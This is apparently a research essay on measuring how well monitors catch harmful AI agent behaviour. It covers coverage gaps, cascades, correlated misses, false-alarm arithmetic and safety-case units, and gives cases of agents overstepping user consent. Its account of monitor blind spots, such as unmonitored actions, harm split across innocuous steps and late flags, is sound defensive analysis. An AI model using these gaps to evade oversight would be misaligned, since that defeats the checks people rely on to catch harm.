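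Companies usually report coverage as a share of all activity, but the formula requires the share of harmful activity. The two are equal only if harm is as common in unmonitored work as in monitored work. If the monitors see 95% of all trajectories but the other 5% contain 3 of the 10 harmful ones, the correct coverage figure is 70%, which lowers end-to-end recall from 60% to 44%.

Claude Code runs many actions without consulting its monitor, including reading and searching files and editing those inside the project. Anthropic reasons that reading and searching change nothing and that users can review edits through version control. If dangerous actions are rare among these, the monitor can check a small share of all actions and still check most of the harmful ones. Anthropic also suspends some broad permissions that users have granted, such as permission to run any shell command, because they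 would let the commands most capable of damage bypass the monitor.

Outsiders rarely get a figure for coverage. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an October 2026 estimate by METR for OpenAI's system as it existed on and before 21 July. METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models through one interface was eligible for monitoring, with "substantial uncertainty in both directions". If coverage of harmful trajectories in the running example were in that range, end-to-end recall would be between 47% and 59%.

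### Why a later stage can't recover an earlier miss

A second stage never receives the cases that the first stage clears, so it can't correct the first stage's misses. If the first stage catches 80% of harmful trajectories, end-to-end recall can't exceed 80%, however good the second stage and the reviewers are. Any later stage can, however, remove false alarms.

Developers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, which gives the second stage more work. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, and Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known harmful examples. If the first stage's scores in the running example follow two bell curves, as in the earlier example, raising its threshold until it flagged only 1% of benign trajectories would cut the second stage's work by 90%. But the first stage's recall would fall from 98% to 84%, so it would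 miss about 1.6 harmful trajectories a day instead of 0.2. The higher threshold would save $4,500 a day on the second stage, which would not be worthwhile if each missed trajectory could do $50,000 of damage.

The same limit applies to longer cascades. The system that OpenAI described in October 2026 for monitoring its internal agents has four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer examined only what the layer before it had flagged, a case that the probes cleared would never reach a person.

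A company can partly avoid this limit by also sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the second stage, but this catches very little additional harm when the first stage is already good. In the running example, a 5% sample would add about 45,000 trajectories a day, increasing the second stage's work by 45%, and would include one of the first stage's misses about once every 100 days. Such a sample is mainly useful for checking how much the first stage misses, though it would need to be very large to prove that the first stage misses almost nothing.

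OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. A detection rate measured on the recorded incidents alone would probably be too high, because a person or a monitor noticed each of them, and unnoticed incidents are probably harder to detect. The simulated attacks and audits could reveal some of what the recorded incidents leave out.

### When stages fail on the same cases

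Developers often test each monitor separately and multiply the results. This gives the right answer only if the monitors' errors are independent, meaning that knowing whether one monitor has misclassified a trajectory doesn't help predict whether another will. In practice, monitors often misclassify the same trajectories.

In a cascade, a harmful trajectory gets through if either stage clears it, so two stages that miss the same trajectories lose fewer in total than two that miss different ones. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 98% and the second 92%, each measured separately on all harmful trajectories. If their misses are independent, the combined recall is the product, 90.2%. It rises to 92% if the second stage would also miss every trajectory that the first misses, and falls to 90% if their misses never overlap.

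Overlapping false alarms can do much more damage. Suppose that separate tests on all benign traffic give false-positive rates of 10% and 0.19%. Multiplying these rates predicts 190 false alerts a day. But if the first stage also flags every benign trajectory that the second stage flags, it removes none of the second stage's false alarms, and reviewers receive 1,900 a day. A legitimate but unusual backup job could easily trigger both stages. The best second stage for a cascade flags the same harmful cases as the first but different benign ones.

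Overlapping misses matter most when any one of a company's monitors can stop an action. Harm then gets through only if all of them miss it, and companies often justify such a system by multiplying the miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this reasoning on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 judges, the number of independent judges that would together miss 5.2%.

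Combining different kinds of monitor worked better. Yang paired one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

A monitor's accuracy on its own also poorly predicted what it added to other monitors. Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rules, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. The new patterns caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

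Yang's results come from prepared examples, and nobody was adapting their behaviour to get past the monitors. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they weren't written for, and their errors were only about halfway to being independent of the judges' errors. Part of the overlap between the judges' errors arises because some actions are hard for any monitor. Yang estimates this part at 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty and misses are defined.

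Other research also finds that language models make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. A company that replaces two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones from one developer may therefore gain less than their separate scores suggest.

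A language model may work better paired with a probe than with another language model. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also improved detection more than combining the two classifiers.

Reviewers' errors can also overlap with the monitors' errors. In most of the Claude Code misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A person reading the same ambiguous request could make the same mistake, so reviewers' recall on blatant test cases would overstate their recall on cases like these.

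Developers can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by inserting synthetic attacks at the start and counting how many remain after each step. If they insert 200, they might find that the monitors see 190, the first stage flags 186, the second passes on 171 and reviewers recognise 120. End-to-end recall on those attacks is then 60%, and each count divided by the one before it gives the conditional rate for that step. The test measures coverage accurately only if the attacks occur in the same places as real activity, because attacks sent straight to the monitor would make coverage look perfect.

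The developers also need to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges asked for human review in 47 of the 560 dangerous cases. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether such requests counted as catches or misses. In a system with reviewers, a request for review is a catch only if a reviewer reads it and recognises the harm.

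## Converting error rates between actions, trajectories and deployments

Error rates measured on single actions usually don't hold for whole trajectories, because every action is another chance for a false alarm. The estimate that a monitor like Claude Code's would produce about 4,000 false alerts a day assumed that the two rates were the same.

### How false alarms add up over a trajectory

Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and flags a trajectory if it flags any action in it. Call the false-positive rate per action f and the number of actions k. The chance that the monitor doesn't flag a particular benign action is 1 − f. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the k actions is (1 − f)^k, so:

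false-positive rate per trajectory = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per action, a benign trajectory of 50 actions has a 4.9% chance of being flagged. The company in the running example would wrongly flag about 49,000 trajectories a day. Someone who mistook 0.1% for the rate per trajectory would expect 1,000.

| False-positive rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
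|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Monitors already in use have rates near the top of this table. Watcher, a monitor built by the AI safety company Apollo Research, blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic, according to the company's *Announcing Watcher Live*. The monitor in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's test. Anthropic also reports at least one block in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company. Independent errors at 0.4% would produce that share if the monitor checked about 26 actions per session, though some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct.

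The choice of unit also affects how much a cascade saves. Watcher uses a fast, cheap language model to filter actions and passes about 6% of them to a more expensive model. If the passed actions were spread independently over trajectories of 50 actions, about 95% of trajectories would contain at least one. The cascade saves a lot if the expensive model judges single actions, but almost nothing if it has to read every trajectory that contains a passed action.

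Using the average length in the formula gives the wrong answer when lengths vary. Suppose 90% of trajectories have 10 actions and the rest have 410, so the average is still 50. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per action, the monitor flags 4.3% of benign trajectories overall but 34% of the long ones. The long trajectories account for about four-fifths of the false alerts.

### The rate per action that a review budget permits

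Solving the formula for f gives the highest rate per action that keeps the rate per trajectory at or below a limit F:

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/k)

When F is small, this is very close to F / k. Five reviewers can handle 1.9 false positives per 10,000 benign trajectories, so with 50 actions in each, the monitor may wrongly flag at most 3.8 actions per million. A per-action false positive rate of 0.1% is about 260 times that limit.

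The limit per action gets stricter as agents work for longer. At 200 actions per trajectory, it falls to about 1 per million. If a company keeps the old limit while its agents' tasks become four times as long, its reviewers will get about four times as many false alerts.

### When false alarms depend on one another

Errors on different actions are rarely independent, but the rate per trajectory has limits even when they aren't. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves that this rate can't exceed the sum of the rates for the individual actions. It also can't be lower than the highest individual rate. For 50 actions at 0.1%, the rate per trajectory must be between 0.1% and 5%. The 4.9% calculated by assuming independence is close to the upper limit.

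The trajectory false-alarm rate is lower when false alarms are concentrated in one benign workflow. Suppose 1% of trajectories are backup jobs, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the actions in them but no other benign actions. The average is still 0.1% per action, or 50,000 wrongly flagged actions a day, but these now fall in about 10,000 trajectories instead of 49,000. Reviewers who examine one alert per trajectory have about a fifth as much work, but people who run backup jobs have nearly every job flagged.

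Rules that count alerts are much more sensitive to dependence between errors. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, about 3 in a million sessions of 50 actions would have three false blocks in a row. But an agent often retries something similar after a block. If each false block gave the next action a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, and the overall rate stayed at 0.4%, this would happen in about 2% of sessions.

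Error rates can also change during a trajectory. *Control OSWorld* (2026) found that honest agents often received high suspicion scores in their first steps, when the monitor had little context. Human approvers' recall falls over time. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic monitor's block rate stayed flat.

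A company can avoid the conversion altogether by setting its threshold on whole trajectories. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever the monitor flags any step of a safe sequence. They run the monitor on n safe sequences and pick the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted false-positive rate

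This keeps the average false-positive rate within the limit no matter how errors within a trajectory depend on one another, provided that the test trajectories resemble those the monitor sees in use. For the limit of 1.9 per 10,000, the company would need at least about 5,200 benign trajectories. With fewer, even a monitor with no false alarms would fail the condition.

*E-valuator* (2025) instead accumulates evidence as a trajectory unfolds, and relies on Ville's inequality. If a running score is never negative, starts at 1 or less, and is never expected to rise on benign trajectories, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α on a benign trajectory is at most α, however long the trajectory. A false-alarm limit of 1.9 per 10,000 would mean flagging a trajectory once its score reached about 5,200. The guarantee depends on good estimates of how likely each sequence of monitor outputs is in benign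 and harmful trajectories. When Schirmer and colleagues tested two versions of the method on solutions to maths problems, one version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one model.

### Recall when harm spans several actions

One flag is enough to bring a trajectory to a reviewer, so recall can rise with the number of harmful actions. If a trajectory contains m harmful actions, and the monitor catches each with probability r independently of the others, then:

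recall per trajectory = 1 − (1 − r)^m

Claude Code's monitor caught 83% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped. If a trajectory contained three such actions, the formula would give a trajectory-level recall of 99.5%.

That is probably too optimistic. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent, and the same misreading could last for a whole session. If these misreadings accounted for 10 of the 17 percentage points of misses and always lasted the whole session, while the other misses were independent, recall over three harmful actions would be about 90%. The miss rate would then be 20 times what the formula gives.

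If errors are not independent, recall per trajectory is at least r and at most m × r or 100%, whichever is lower. The monitor's recall over three actions could therefore be anywhere from 83% to 100%. When errors tend to occur together, assuming independence gives a cautious overestimate of the share of benign trajectories flagged but a dangerous overestimate of recall.

Blocking every harmful action is harder than catching at least one. If an agent attempts three deletions and each alone would do damage, the chance of blocking all three is 0.83³, or 57%, if the monitor's errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance is between 49% and 83%. A company that wants to prevent the damage should use these figures, not the 99.5% chance of catching at least one deletion.

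False alarms can also inflate recall measured per trajectory. In a trajectory of 50 actions with one harmful action, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action has a 4.8% chance of flagging at least one of the 49 benign actions. At a false-positive rate of 2%, that chance would be 63%, so the monitor would appear to catch most harmful trajectories even if it never flagged a harmful action. It would also flag 64% of benign trajectories of the same length.

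### Harm that no single action shows

A command that deletes a production database is harmful by itself, so testers can label that action and check whether the monitor catches it. Other harms consist of several actions that are each acceptable alone. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

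In the second case, neither label is correct for the individual clicks. If testers label them harmful, the monitor must flag clicks that are identical to legitimate ones. If testers label them benign, a monitor that flags nothing gets a perfect score on the actions but misses the fraud. Only a longer record of activity can be labeled correctly, so recall is meaningful only for a monitor that examines that record.

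Hu and Wang prove that if a monitor sees only one action at a time, its recall on single actions can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between harmful and benign actions. This distance runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose three actions together cause harm, and each has a distance of only 0.01 from benign activity. A monitor that flags 0.1% of benign actions then has at most a 3.3% chance of flagging at least one of the three. This limit holds whether or not the monitor's detections of the three actions are independent.

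The paper's experiments are consistent with the proof. On one benchmark, a trained detector that judged steps separately had an AUROC of about 0.50 for harm of this kind, no better than chance. Giving it the pieces joined into one text didn't help, but a monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together as a single object had an AUROC of 1.00. In another test, the step-by-step monitor's recall stayed at 2% to 3% when the permitted false-positive rate was raised from 1% to 10%. The experiments mostly concern harmful code in three pieces, so they don't establish how well checking steps together would work for longer tasks or other harms.

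Even a trajectory can be too small a unit for detecting harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes harms, such as a gradual loss of users' autonomy, that build up over many interactions without any single event crossing a detectable threshold. Detecting them requires comparisons across a population of users.

The boundaries of a trajectory also matter when one agent delegates work to another. In Claude Code, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its monitor when the first agent hands over the task, and again on the second agent's full action history before the results go back. A company that counted the two agents' work as unrelated trajectories could record both as harmless and miss that the user never wanted the delegated task.

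The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both at which steps violations occur and how often a trajectory contains any violation. Per-step figures help developers find faults and enforce rules that must hold at every step, such as never revealing a password. Per-trajectory figures are better for release decisions, because a system can look safe on average and still have rare catastrophic sequences of steps.

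### From trajectories to a deployment

The expected number of misses in a deployment follows from three numbers:

expected misses = volume × prevalence × miss rate

In the running example, this is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1, or one a day. The chance that a given trajectory is both harmful and missed is one in a million. If trajectories are independent, the chance that none of a million is a miss is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is almost exactly exp(−1). In general:

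chance of at least one miss = 1 − exp(−expected misses)

The company therefore has a 63% chance of at least one miss on any day. Over 90 days it should expect 90 misses, and the chance of having none is negligible.

| Deployment | Period | Expected misses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 1,000 trajectories a day | 90 days | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| Running example | 1 hour | 0.04 | 4.1% |
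| Running example | 1 day | 1 | 63% |
| Running example, end-to-end recall of 60% | 1 day | 4 | 98% |
| Running example | 90 days | 90 | Practically 100% |

The monitor is equally accurate in the pilot and the full deployment. A pilot with no misses is thus weak evidence that the full deployment will have none. The fourth row uses the end-to-end recall from the earlier cascade example, which is the right figure if harm continues whenever a reviewer fails to recognise it.

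The formula can also convert a target for the whole deployment into a maximum miss rate. To have at most a 5% chance of any miss in 90 days, the company must keep expected misses below about 0.051. With 900 harmful trajectories in that period, the miss rate could be no higher than 1 in 17,500. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught 99.7% of injection attacks at their 10% false-positive limit. Its miss rate of about 1 in 330 is about 50 times too high. Reducing how often agents attempt harm would lower expected misses just as effectively as improving the monitor.

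Prevalence is an average over very different tasks. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, point out that an agent can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one safe run reveals little about rare unsafe ones. They search the possible trajectories and calculate the probability that the agent stays safe. If one routine task has a 1% chance of producing a harmful trajectory and a company runs it 1,000 times a day, that task alone produces 10 harmful trajectories a day on average. However, the calculation leaves out trajectories below a chosen likelihood, and a deployment with a million trajectories a day may well produce some of those.

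### Shared blind spots and agents acting together

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a company usually runs the same monitor on all of them, so the monitor's misses tend to be correlated. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of misses, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor cannot detect the kind of harm the agents do and misses all of it, and a 90% chance that it misses none. Its average recall is still 90%, and the company should still expect 90 misses in 90 days. But the chance of at least one miss is now about 10% instead of nearly 100%, and if the monitor cannot detect the harm, it will miss about 900 harmful trajectories. This is better for the company if a single miss would be a catastrophe, and worse if the company could survive 90 scattered incidents but not 900 of the same kind.

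There is some evidence that a monitor's misses share causes. Apollo Research tested Claude Code's monitor with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more context. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If each miss had a different cause, a few general changes probably wouldn't have fixed so many.

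However misses depend on each other, the chance of at least one miss is at most the expected number of misses, and at least that number divided by the largest possible number of misses. For the pilot, the upper limit is 9%, barely above the 8.6% calculated by assuming misses are independent, so a company with few expected misses can use it safely. Once expected misses reach one, the upper limit is 100% and therefore useless, so the company needs evidence about how its misses cluster.

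When agents act together, the trajectory is a misleading unit for measuring recall. Suppose one harmful operation consists of 1,000 trajectories, somewhat fewer than the transcripts in the Hugging Face hack. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each one, it would almost certainly flag at least one, which might be enough to expose the operation. If all 1,000 fell into the same blind spot, it would flag none. An average recall of 1% is compatible with both outcomes. For coordinated activity, a company should count operations as well as trajectories, and shouldn't assume that more agents mean more independent chances of detection.

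### Flags that come too late

Recall per trajectory usually counts a flag at any point as a success. A flag raised after irreversible damage is too late to prevent that damage, though it can still help people learn from the incident.

Pramod and colleagues divide recall into three parts, according to whether the first flag comes before, during or after the harm window. The median window lasted 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per alert is unlikely to intervene within two messages unless the system pauses the agent first.

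*StepShield* measures timing differently, using an early intervention rate. This is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the first flag comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. A language-model judge achieved 89%, and the pattern-matching detector achieved 23%, about the same as flagging a random step. The detector's recall was 86%, but on average its first flag came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Multiplying each rate by recall gives the share of all rogue trajectories first flagged within that window, which is 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern-matching detector. This measure is still generous for a theft that takes a single command, because a flag one step after the theft counts as early.

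A method that waits for more evidence can improve recall but leave less time to prevent harm. In the maths tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a simple threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, on average. The methods that accumulate evidence caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later. That delay may be acceptable if nobody has read the wrong answer yet, but it may be too long to stop an agent that can send money at step 10 of 50.

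Late flags change the deployment calculation too. Suppose that 3 of the 9 harmful trajectories the monitor flags each day have already done their damage. The company still fails to learn about only one harmful trajectory a day, but it fails to prevent harm from four, and the chance of at least one such failure to prevent harm on a given day rises from 63% to 98%. Any delay before a person responds adds to the number of these failures. SecurityBrief New Zealand described an OpenAI system for monitoring internal coding agents that reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, which is too late to stop harm done during the interaction.

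A late flag can still prevent the next case. If a new fault causes ten harmful trajectories a day and a late flag on the first day leads to a fix by the second, the company avoids about 890 of the 900 that would otherwise have occurred over 90 days. Anthropic used monitoring for this purpose when it searched transcripts of past evaluations and found errors in how it had configured its test environments. Late detection is valuable for harm that the company can tolerate once but not repeatedly. If the first occurrence would be catastrophic, only flags that lead to a response before the irreversible action should count towards recall.

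## Which failure probability a safety case should state

The monitor in the running example misses one harmful trajectory a day. The company could correctly report the monitor's failure probability as either 1 in 50 million or nearly 100%.

| Unit | Chance that harm occurs and the monitor misses it |
|---|---|
| One action | 1 in 50 million |
| One trajectory | 1 in a million |
| One day of use | 63% |
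| 90 days of use | Practically 100% |

(The first row assumes one harmful action per harmful trajectory.) The company could also report the 10% miss rate, which is conditional on harm occurring. The figures in the table, however, also depend on how often agents do harm. A safety case therefore has to state the unit of a failure probability and what the probability is conditional on.

### The case for each unit

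Rates per action are the easiest to test. Developers can label a few thousand commands, run the monitor on them and trace every error to a particular command. A blocking monitor also decides on one action at a time, so its false-positive rate per action measures how often it interrupts work.

However, a rate per action doesn't reflect the number of actions. If the company runs ten times as many agents on the same kind of work, the chance of a missed harm per action stays at 1 in 50 million, but the misses rise from one a day to ten. That chance can also halve without any gain in safety, if an update makes agents issue twice as many commands to do the same work.

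Rates per trajectory match the way people judge harm, since a reviewer usually decides whether an agent stole data or sabotaged an experiment over a whole session. METR (2026) used this unit in early tests of how well monitors catch misbehaving agents. It set the monitor's threshold so that 5% of runs in which the agent did only its main task would trigger a false alarm. The six main tasks would take a person between 2 minutes and 4 hours. Because long trajectories give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, a company whose agents mostly did four-hour tasks could see a rate much higher than 5% at the same threshold. A safety case that states a rate per trajectory should therefore also state how long the trajectories are.

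A probability for the whole deployment describes the risk that people bear. Customers want to know whether an agent will leak their data this year, however many commands it runs. But this probability depends on how common harmful actions are, which nobody knows well, and on where a deployment begins and ends. If a company divides one deployment into ten, each with an independent 5% chance of a miss, it has a 40% chance of at least one miss. Similarly, if a 90-day safety case accepts a 5% chance of a miss, renewing it four times a year means accepting a chance of about 19% a year.

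The main claim in a safety case should still be about the deployment, because it is the only one of the three that gets worse as use grows. A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, and the amount of use is part of that setting. The company can then derive a minimum recall per trajectory from the main claim and test the monitor against it.

A safety case needs a separate limit on missed harm for each level of severity, whatever the unit, because a single limit could hide rare catastrophes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score from the probability that an agent violates a constraint, multiplied by the expected severity. The paper keeps this score out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other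 1%.

### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Engineers who design automatic protection for factories and railways faced this choice of unit long ago. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for their field, functional safety, is IEC 61508. It uses one measure of failure for protections that rarely have to act and another for those that act often or all the time.

A demand is an event that requires the protection to act, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 7. Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain that how often demands occur determines which measure of failure to use. An emergency valve that almost never has to open can be broken for months unnoticed, and this does no harm until the next demand. Engineers therefore measure its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when it has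 to. A railway signalling system has to work constantly, and any dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, so engineers measure the number of dangerous failures per hour. The standard puts the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year.

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the IEC 61511 limits for both measures. IEC 61511 is a related standard for the process industry. Each row is a safety integrity level (SIL), and level 4 is the strictest.

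| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 per billion hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 per billion hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 per billion hours |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 per billion hours |

Numbers like these mean little without their unit. Rabanser and colleagues say that SIL 4 requires a "dangerous failure probability" below 0.00001, which matches neither column.

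A simple formula connects the two measures for a protection that acts on demand. The automation company Omron reproduces the IEC's explanation of it in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

This is the calculation of expected misses in different terms. The demand rate is the number of harmful trajectories in a given time, and the probability of failure on demand is the miss rate.

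Lundteigen and colleagues apply the formula to a flare system, which burns off excess gas. When pressure in a drum gets too high, an automatic valve should open, and if it doesn't, a mechanical backup should. The whole system may fail only once in 10,000 years, and the figures imply that the backup fails 1 time in 100. The valve may therefore fail on 0.5% of demands if there are two a year (SIL 2), but on only 0.05% if there are 20 (SIL 3). A limit on dangerous failures per hour would be the same in both cases. For functions with frequent demands, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on how to choose.

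### How well a monitor fits

A monitor is more like the controller of a car's airbag than a railway signal. The controller runs whenever the car does but has to fire the airbag only in a crash. Similarly, a monitor reads activity all the time, but only a harmful action places a demand on it. The miss rate is therefore the natural counterpart of the probability of failure on demand. A recall of 90% corresponds to a probability of 0.1, which is just too high for the lowest safety level.

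But the running example has about 3,650 demands a year, so IEC 61508 would class its monitor as a high-demand system and count failures per hour. One miss a day is about 0.04 misses per hour, more than 4,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

Monitors differ from hardware in a few ways. A valve normally either works or is broken, and its probability of failure on demand is mainly the share of time it spends broken without anyone knowing. In the flare example, this is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests, so testing twice as often halves it. A monitor with a 10% miss rate misses that share of harmful trajectories even when it is working properly, and testing it more often measures the rate but doesn't lower it.

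Outages are a better match, because a monitor that stops receiving an agent's records misses everything until somebody notices. With 10 harmful trajectories a day, a one-hour outage has a 34% chance of including at least one. Planted test attacks can reveal an outage quickly, and a monitor can be tested far more often than a valve. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that in a stricter version of the flare example, with 20 demands a year, the valve would need 359 tests a year. They consider this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear the valve out.

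The formula for the hazard rate also requires the protection to be adequately independent of the equipment it protects. According to the IEC text, a shared cause of failure raises the hazard rate. AI monitors are especially exposed to shared causes, because an agent and its monitor can misread a user's request in the same way, so that the agent oversteps and the monitor approves. A miss rate measured on attacks that people wrote would then understate how often the monitor misses the harm that agents actually do.

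Functional safety treats false alarms separately from misses. According to Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a protection that acts on demand has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. If the protection acts without a demand, engineers call this a spurious trip, and they count spurious trips per unit of time. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that spurious trips can themselves be dangerous. A false trip of a railway signalling system forces staff to direct trains manually, which makes human error more likely. Similarly, users might switch off a monitor that blocks harmless work too often, so a limit on misses needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms.

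Failure on demand is the better measure for severe harms that agents rarely attempt, as long as the safety case also limits how often the harm may occur. For everyday harms such as careless deletions, a limit on missed cases per month is simpler, and the company can learn from experience whether it is meeting that limit.

### Working down from a limit

If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of any miss in 90 days, it must keep expected misses over that period below about 0.051. Dividing 0.051 by the miss rate gives the maximum number of harmful trajectories the deployment can produce in those 90 days without exceeding the accepted risk.

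| End-to-end recall | Harmful trajectories permitted in 90 days | Equivalent prevalence among 90 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 1.4 in a billion |
| 90% | 0.5 | 5.7 in a billion |
| 99% | 5 | 57 in a billion |
| 99.9% | 51 | 570 in a billion |
| 99.9943% | 900 | 10,000 in a billion |

The company expects 900 harmful trajectories in that time, so it needs a recall of about 99.994%. With 90% recall, the expected number would have to be only about 0.5 for the whole period, which is 1,750 times lower.

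In functional safety terms, a recall of 99.994% is a probability of failure on demand within SIL 4, the strictest level. But the company's limit amounts to about 24,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, which is too many even for SIL 1. The same requirement looks extremely strict per demand but lax per hour because the company expects so many demands.

No plausible improvement to the monitor would be enough, so the company has to change something else. It could restrict the limit to irreversible harm. If only 9 of the 900 harmful trajectories would do irreversible damage, the required recall for those 9 would fall to 99.4%. Or it could add a second protection, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach). A sandbox that contained 99% of the harm the monitor missed would also lower the required recall to 99.4%. With both changes, the required recall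 would fall to 43%.

That last figure assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, so it would be unwise to rely on it. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face hack that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. Still, the calculation shows why a moderately good monitor can be worth having as one of several protections, even though it is far too weak to be the only one.

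### Dividing the limit among steps and components

A limit for a whole deployment is too broad to give to the team that runs one part of the monitoring. The company can divide the limit into smaller ones, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Dividing 5% equally over 90 days allows a 0.056% chance of a miss each day. Dividing it equally among 90 million trajectories allows a chance of about 0.56 in a billion for each trajectory.

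The company can divide permitted misses among the stages of monitoring in a similar way. Each harmful trajectory that escapes is missed at exactly one stage, so the misses at each stage add up to the total. Suppose the company permits 5% of harmful trajectories to escape. It might allow 1% to go unseen, 2.5% to be seen but not flagged, and 1.5% to reach reviewers who wrongly dismiss them. Reviewers would receive 96.5% of the harmful trajectories, so they could dismiss at most about 1.6% of these. If experiments showed that they dismissed far more, the company would have to allow more misses in review and fewer at the other stages.

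Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the same rule to AI risk more generally. CENTRY is a proposed framework that continually estimates how much risk comes from an AI system's data, hardware and model, and intervenes to keep each below its own limit. A company using it first chooses a total probability of failure, δ, for the next T steps. Banerjee and Raju prove that all three risks will stay within their limits throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the failure probabilities allotted to each component at each step add up to no more than δ. In the simplest version, every component gets an equal share at every step:

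permitted failure probability = δ / (3T)

If the total allowed failure probability is 5% over 90 daily steps, each component may have at most a 0.0185% chance of exceeding its limit on any day.

The proof also requires the system to estimate these probabilities accurately. If an estimate could be too low by some amount, the company has to subtract that amount from the permitted probability. An error of 0.01 percentage points would lower the limit to 0.0085%, and with an error above 0.0185 points even an estimate of zero would fail. Checking the estimates against experience would be very slow, because an event with a daily probability of 0.0185% happens about once in 15 years. Banerjee and Raju say that users must establish the accuracy of the estimates for each system. For rare harms, establishing that accuracy is the hard part of the problem, and dividing up the limit does not solve it.

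An equal division is also rarely best. Banerjee and Raju recommend it mainly when there is no good reason to favour one component or step. A company that can cheaply extend its monitoring to the last 1% of traffic should do so, and allocate more of the allowed failure probability to errors that are expensive to reduce.

### If nobody knows the prevalence

All of this relies on an assumed number of harmful trajectories, which is open to a serious objection. The company can't count the harmful trajectories it misses. The number can also change, because a new model may behave differently from the last one and people who misuse agents choose how often to try. If 10 harmful trajectories a day could become 1,000 next month, a failure probability calculated from 10 gives false reassurance.

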